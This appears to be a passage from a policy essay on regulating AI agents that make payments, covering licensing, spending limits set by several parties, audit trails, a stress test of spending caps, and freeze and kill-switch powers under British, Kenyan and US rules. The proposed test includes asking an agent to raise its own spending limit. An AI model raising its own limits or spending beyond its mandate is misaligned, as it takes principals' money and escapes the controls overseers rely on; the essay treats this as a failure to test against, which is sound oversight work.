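The regulator should always license the provider, and should license the operator whenever it holds customers' money or provides another regulated service. Albu reports the FCA's warning that calling itself a technology firm does not remove a company's need for authorisation, and that Parliament decides where the boundary lies. Licensing individual AI agents would achieve little, because an operator can create thousands of them in a day and only the operator can pay a fine.

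A licensed mobile money issuer may not need another licence to offer these accounts. In Kenya, it has to give the central bank 30 days' notice of a substantial change to its service, such as a new electronic channel. Opening accounts to AI agents would probably count as such a change. Before the first payment, the central bank could use the notice to ask for the proposed limits and test results.

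#### Trustees and limits

The trustee's job is the same as in mobile money, since the float needs the same protection whether a person or software spends it. Trustees should not also approve AI agents' purchases, because they would have to judge thousands of payments a day.

Several parties should help set limits because each has its own bias. A provider that earns fees on payments benefits from high limits. An operator also favors high limits because it wants its agent to finish every task, and it loses no money from mistakes unless it is liable for them. The principal bears the loss, but may not know how often agents fail. A regulator could set a maximum for accounts opened with simple identity checks and let principals choose any lower limit. The regulator should not set each household's limit, because it can't know whether a $200 loss would be a nuisance or a month's food budget.

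#### Audit

Britain's new safeguarding rules require most payment firms to have a financial audit, which checks that the money is there. The audit would not reveal a spending cap that fails when two sub-agents pay at once. A technical tester could open an account with $200 and a $150 daily limit, then try to spend $151, send two $80 payments at the same time and ask the agent to raise its own limit. The provider passes if it refuses the $151 payment, one of the $80 payments and the higher limit.

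Kenya requires issuers to keep an audit trail for every payment from start to finish. When an AI agent makes the payment, that trail begins after the principal has given the instruction, so it shows that the agent paid $180 but not that the principal had said $100. The operator should therefore keep the original instruction and the mandate for as long as the provider keeps the payment record.

#### Suspension

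The principal should be able to freeze one agent immediately. British law already requires payment providers to let customers report unauthorised use of a payment instrument at any time, and to block the instrument once told. After reporting, the customer is not liable for further unauthorised payments unless she acted fraudulently. In the United States, telling the bank that the agent may no longer pay has a similar effect, because the bank can no longer treat the agent's later transfers as authorised on the ground that the consumer gave it access.

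The provider needs a switch that stops all of one operator's agents. A British provider's contract can let it block an instrument on reasonable grounds, including security and suspected fraud. The provider must tell the customer why, beforehand if possible. Buying 72 eggs by mistake isn't fraud and isn't clearly a security problem, so the contract should list repeated mistakes as a separate reason for blocking an agent.

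A regulator's usual power to suspend a provider is too broad for stopping one faulty AI agent. If Kenya's central bank suspends an issuer, the issuer must stop all transfers and the bank that holds the trust's money must stop dealing with it. Every subscriber would lose access to their money because of one faulty shopping assistant. Suspension may also come too late, because the central bank must first let the issuer respond, and AI agents could spend millions of dollars in minutes. A power to order every provider to block a named operator or model would work better, because people could still make their own payments.

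The Bank of England has raised the possibility of rules for autonomous agents, along with "kill switches" to protect markets from system-wide harm, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Such a switch needs a rule for turning payments back on. Under British law, a payment provider must unblock a payment instrument as soon as practicable once the reason for blocking it has gone. For an AI agent, the operator should first show that it has fixed the fault, and the principal should then decide whether to let the agent spend again.
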